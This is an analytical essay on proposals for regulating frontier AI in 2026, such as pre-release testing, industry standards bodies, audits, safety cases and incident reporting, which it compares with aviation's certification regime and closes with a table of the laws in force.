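Amodei's June proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for these dangers. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly.

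Despite the comparison with the FAA, the tests would mostly measure what a model could do in the worst case, which is closer to control authority than to a failure rate. That is a sensible priority for biological weapons. But an agent that wrongly cancels one insurance policy in 1,000 would pass, because its mistakes fall outside the four dangers.

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, was narrower than the essay. According to Truthout, the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developers' control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, before federal judges in Washington, and AI companies might pay the evaluators. When the FAA judges a design, it treats a failure that would kill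 two people as catastrophic, and regulators restricted the A320 after 22 minor injuries because they feared much worse. An aircraft manufacturer must also show that its design is safe before anyone may use it, whereas under the draft bill the government would have to show that a model was dangerous.

Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policies. Amodei (2026) then published a more demanding outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. It included risk assessments before companies train an advanced model or use it internally, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor.

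Critics quoted by Common Dreams think this is still too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers the waiting periods too short. Bullock agrees with many of the proposals but says Anthropic should be judged by its lobbying, because the October draft is the only federal bill it has backed. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine what a model might do in future, so case-by-case approval could give dangerous development official endorsement. Their argument is the most serious challenge to the comparison with aviation, because the FAA's method starts from a list of the ways a function can fail.

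#### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different institution. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US brokers fund and a government commission supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to sell the model in the United States.

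An industry body could help with the shortage of testers by paying salaries that attract people with the right skills. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding with the credit-rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that the writing of safety standards be funded only from outside the industry, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a certificate issued at one moment does not suit a system that keeps changing, and that thirty-day reviews would need a measurement science that does not yet exist.

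The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an OpenAI framework. It finds that the framework describes the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would carry out assessments.

#### Singapore's suggestion

At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, Singapore proposed a framework convention, a treaty that sets general commitments and leaves the details to later agreements. *Look to the Skies* reports that Singapore and Germany also called for mandatory testing and incident reporting. The essay suggests learning from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which was created during the Second World War and whose rules now cover an industry that carries 5 billion passengers a year.

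Shared rules would make it harder for a developer to avoid scrutiny by moving abroad. But the aviation organisation only sets standards. National regulators enforce them, and certify and ground aircraft, so a treaty for AI would do little in a country without such a regulator.

#### Independent audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine AI companies as well as their models, because a model can cause harm inside a company before anyone releases it. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. They also propose a body that would oversee the auditors and could remove their accreditation.

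MCAS supports the case for outside auditors, who would not depend on the company for their salaries and could insist on seeing the final design. Brundage and colleagues say outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". The international reviewers of the MAX thought company staff could do some of the checking. Even if they were right, an AI company's own safety report would be weak evidence unless someone outside could check the system it describes.

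#### Safety cases

A safety case would make a developer set out its whole argument, so that critics could attack the weakest step. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their policies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety engineering, think that AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method. Many AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and Feakins and colleagues note that testing without crashes is only part of the argument. They would start the safety case before training and keep revising it until the developer retires the system.

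#### Protected incident reporting

Incident reports would help people count failures. Several proposals in Congress would require companies to report incidents, and PYMNTS describes a plan by Representative Nathaniel Moran to put this requirement in a separate bill that might pass sooner. Aviation also protects individuals who report, through NASA's confidential system. If only companies had to report, they would report the incidents that managers know about and consider serious, but an engineer who noticed something odd might still keep quiet.

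Utah's legislature considered a bill that would have required incident reports within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it passed a House committee without opposition but died in the state Senate after the White House objected.

### What is law in December 2026

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
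| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Adds duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Requires safety assessments, documentation and human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Require developers to disclose safety procedures and report serious incidents | Law, with New York's starting in January 2027 |
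| US executive order of June 2026 | Invites developers to submit models for review | In effect, but voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Would require audits, transparency reports and incident reports | Bill in the House |
| Amodei's agency and waiting periods | Would let the government block a release | Proposal |
| Hassabis's standards body | Would test models before release | Proposal |
| Singapore's convention | Would set international rules | Proposal |

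The National Law Review reported the European postponement in July, and the legal publisher Mondaq gives the starting date of New York's law. Levy and Perl add that companies mostly certify their own compliance under the European rules, and that no major set of AI rules gives a number for acceptable risk.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, as part of a larger draft. As introduced, the act would stop states from imposing their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting. Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has been rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Democrats will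 control both chambers from January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto them.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan is the closest proposal to a type certificate, since it would require federal approval before the release of any high-risk system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the plan is not yet a bill and does not define an AI company. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) supports creating a new regulator but doubts that Congress still has the constitutional power to make it independent of the president, which might leave it exposed to political pressure. The FAA, as part of the Department of Transportation, is not independent in that sense either, so aviation's record does not depend on full independence.

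### How much one industry can prove

People cite aviation because of its good safety record, which makes it a biased sample of one. An industry picked at random might have been credit rating, where customers paid for their own assessments and the system failed badly in 2008. Nuclear power has strict regulators and safety cases but, as Downer argues, lacks aviation's stable designs.

Aviation also had nearly all the favourable conditions together, so its record cannot show which of them mattered most. Cases within aviation where some conditions were missing help a little. Concorde had strong regulators and makers who suffered from its failure, but few flights and few similar designs to learn from. The MAX had a long service record behind it, but regulators did not have an accurate description of MCAS.

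Medicine may be a closer comparison for general-purpose AI. US regulators approve a drug for particular uses based on trials, but doctors may prescribe it for others, including untested ones. Amodei mentions drugs alongside aircraft and cars, and complains that a drug takes seven to eight years to get through regulation. Researchers would learn more about general-purpose models from a study of how often untested uses of approved drugs turned out to be harmful, and how long regulators took to notice, than from another decade of safe flights.
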